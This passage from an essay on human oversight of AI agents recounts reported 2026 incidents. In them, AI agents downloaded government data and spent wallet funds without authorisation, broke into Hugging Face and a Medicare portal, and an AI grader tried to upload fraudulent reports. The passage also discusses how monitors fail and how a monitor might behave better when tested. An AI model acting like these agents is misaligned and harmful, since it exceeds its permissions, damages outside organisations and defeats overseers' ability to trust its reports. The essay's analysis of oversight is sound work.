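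*Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) proposes a more general rule. Machines would do every check that can be automated, and people would approve only changes to lasting decisions and to the rules for how parts of a system interact, which are a small share of all changes. The proposal has no data behind it, and it depends on somebody recognising which changes involve a decision. That may be difficult, since the defects in the coding experiment looked like routine work.

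### What went wrong in 2026

By October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases in which its AI agents did things nobody had authorised. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported that most of them happened in May or June, but that OpenAI didn't discover or disclose them until months later. One agent downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website without permission. Another made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers hadn't given it. Both agents had questioned in their written reasoning whether they should go ahead, so a person who read it in time could have seen the problem without special expertise.

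In the most serious case, agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that an OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission in late May. The people who led the response to a related problem on 5 July didn't know how significant that earlier activity was. They fixed what they could see, and testing resumed. The agents got into Hugging Face's systems on 11 July, but the investigation that uncovered what they had done began only after an alert on 19 July.

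The agents worked faster than human intruders would have, but the warning signs were there for more than six weeks before the break-in. One team at OpenAI had the information and another had the authority to act. An ordinary message between them might have been enough. Musk's link between a person and a machine wouldn't have made anyone realise that another team needed to know.

The breach of a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, spread the same problem across two organisations. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the dates from documents that the government released to parliament:

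| Event | Date in 2026 | Days since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| An OpenAI agent breaches the portal | 19 June | |
| OpenAI has a record of the breach | By 12 August | Up to 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 10 September | At least 29 |
| The Prime Minister's office learns of it | 19 September | 9 |

OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of past runs, so the first delay was partly a problem of volume, which calls for automated monitoring. The second delay came after OpenAI knew about the breach. It emailed an inbox for tips from the public, where staff found the message almost 36 hours later and began checking whether it was genuine. Typing speed accounted for none of the 92 days. Anthony Albanese, the Australian prime minister, said that the disclosure took "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

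Outsiders may also not hear about an incident because the company doesn't tell them. Reuters revealed that agents had hijacked a German wiki forum, an incident OpenAI hadn't disclosed (MacDonald, 2026, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). Later that month, OpenAI published six more cases and introduced a new process for staff to report safety problems (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*).

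People did use their authority once they understood what had happened. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training in August and moved resources to safety. The decision didn't bind other companies, and Anthropic saw no need to pause, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*.

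### Outside investigators

OpenAI reported that it had worked with outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check its understanding of the Hugging Face incident. METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study AI risks, separately investigated the models' misbehaviour and published their own report on the same day as OpenAI's.

An independent investigation can include information that a company might leave out of its own account. This one came after the break-in, so it could only help prevent future incidents. An outsider with access to both of OpenAI's teams in early July might have made the connection in time.

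Outside investigators also lack authority. A bank has to take an examiner seriously because a regulator can fine or close the bank. METR can publish a warning, but it can't order OpenAI to stop training a model. Even a perfect brain implant wouldn't give investigators that power, but a law could, whether or not they had implants.

### Events too fast for anyone

Some events happen too fast for a person to decide anything. People take about a quarter of a second to react to even a simple signal, and an AI that writes 1,000 tokens a second would produce 250 in that time. An implant could remove the need to move a hand, but the person would still have to notice the signal and choose a response, so no plausible link between brain and computer would let someone judge a millisecond-long event before it ended.

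Share trading has had this problem for years. On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by several per cent in a few minutes as automated traders sold to one another. An exchange's software then paused trading in an important futures contract for five seconds, and prices began to recover soon afterwards. The exchange had set the rule for the pause in advance, so nobody had to make the decision at the time.

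A preset rule works only if its authors foresaw the problem. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unwanted orders to the market. The staff took about 45 minutes to stop it, and the firm lost more than $440 million. The trades were too fast for anyone to approve, but 45 minutes was plenty of time to order a shutdown. The staff didn't understand the fault, and one of their attempted repairs made it worse. A preset limit on losses would have protected the firm even though nobody knew what was wrong.

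OpenAI now relies on both preset rules and delegation. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system for stopping models that also halts their output if the system itself fails. The company uses four automated layers of monitoring to flag possible problems before people respond, according to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). AI reviewers can cover far more than people can, and OpenAI reports that they found some problems that seemed imperceptible to the human users in the conversations.

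Delegating oversight to an AI monitor deals with the speed gap but raises the question of whether the monitor can be trusted. In the hospital-data case, an AI grader marked some of the agent's answers as correct and others as incorrect, and didn't consistently flag the unauthorised access. In another case, on 6 October, a grader itself tried to upload fraudulent reports about its findings, Forlini reported. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers, warns that the company's monitoring can miss problems and flag legitimate activity.

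Adding monitors helps if they fail in different ways. Suppose each of two monitors misses 10 per cent of dangerous actions. If their mistakes are independent, only 1 per cent of dangerous actions get past both. If they are copies of one model with the same blind spots, 10 per cent still do. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, discussion raised the accuracy of seven AI judges based on different models from 58 to 64 per cent. When all seven were copies of one model, accuracy fell from 51 to 48 per cent, a change that could be due to chance. Judges in the minority tended to give in to the majority, even when they were right.

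A person with a brain link would have to delegate too. If the AI in Musk's third layer could respond to an attack within a millisecond, it would act long before its owner's brain registered the attack, so it would have to follow rules set in advance or use its own judgement. A company that ran the same AI on a server as a monitor could respond just as quickly, but its staff couldn't supervise the AI while it acted either.

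People can take their time deciding which AI monitors to trust. They can spend months testing a monitor on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, pay one team to fool it and another to improve it, and have outsiders repeat the tests. This work needs expertise and access, but little of it depends on how fast the testers type. The results become unreliable if the monitor can distinguish tests from real use and behaves better during tests. Testers would then need a way to find out how it behaves when it detects no sign of testing. The AI inside a brain link would need the same examination before anyone connected to it.
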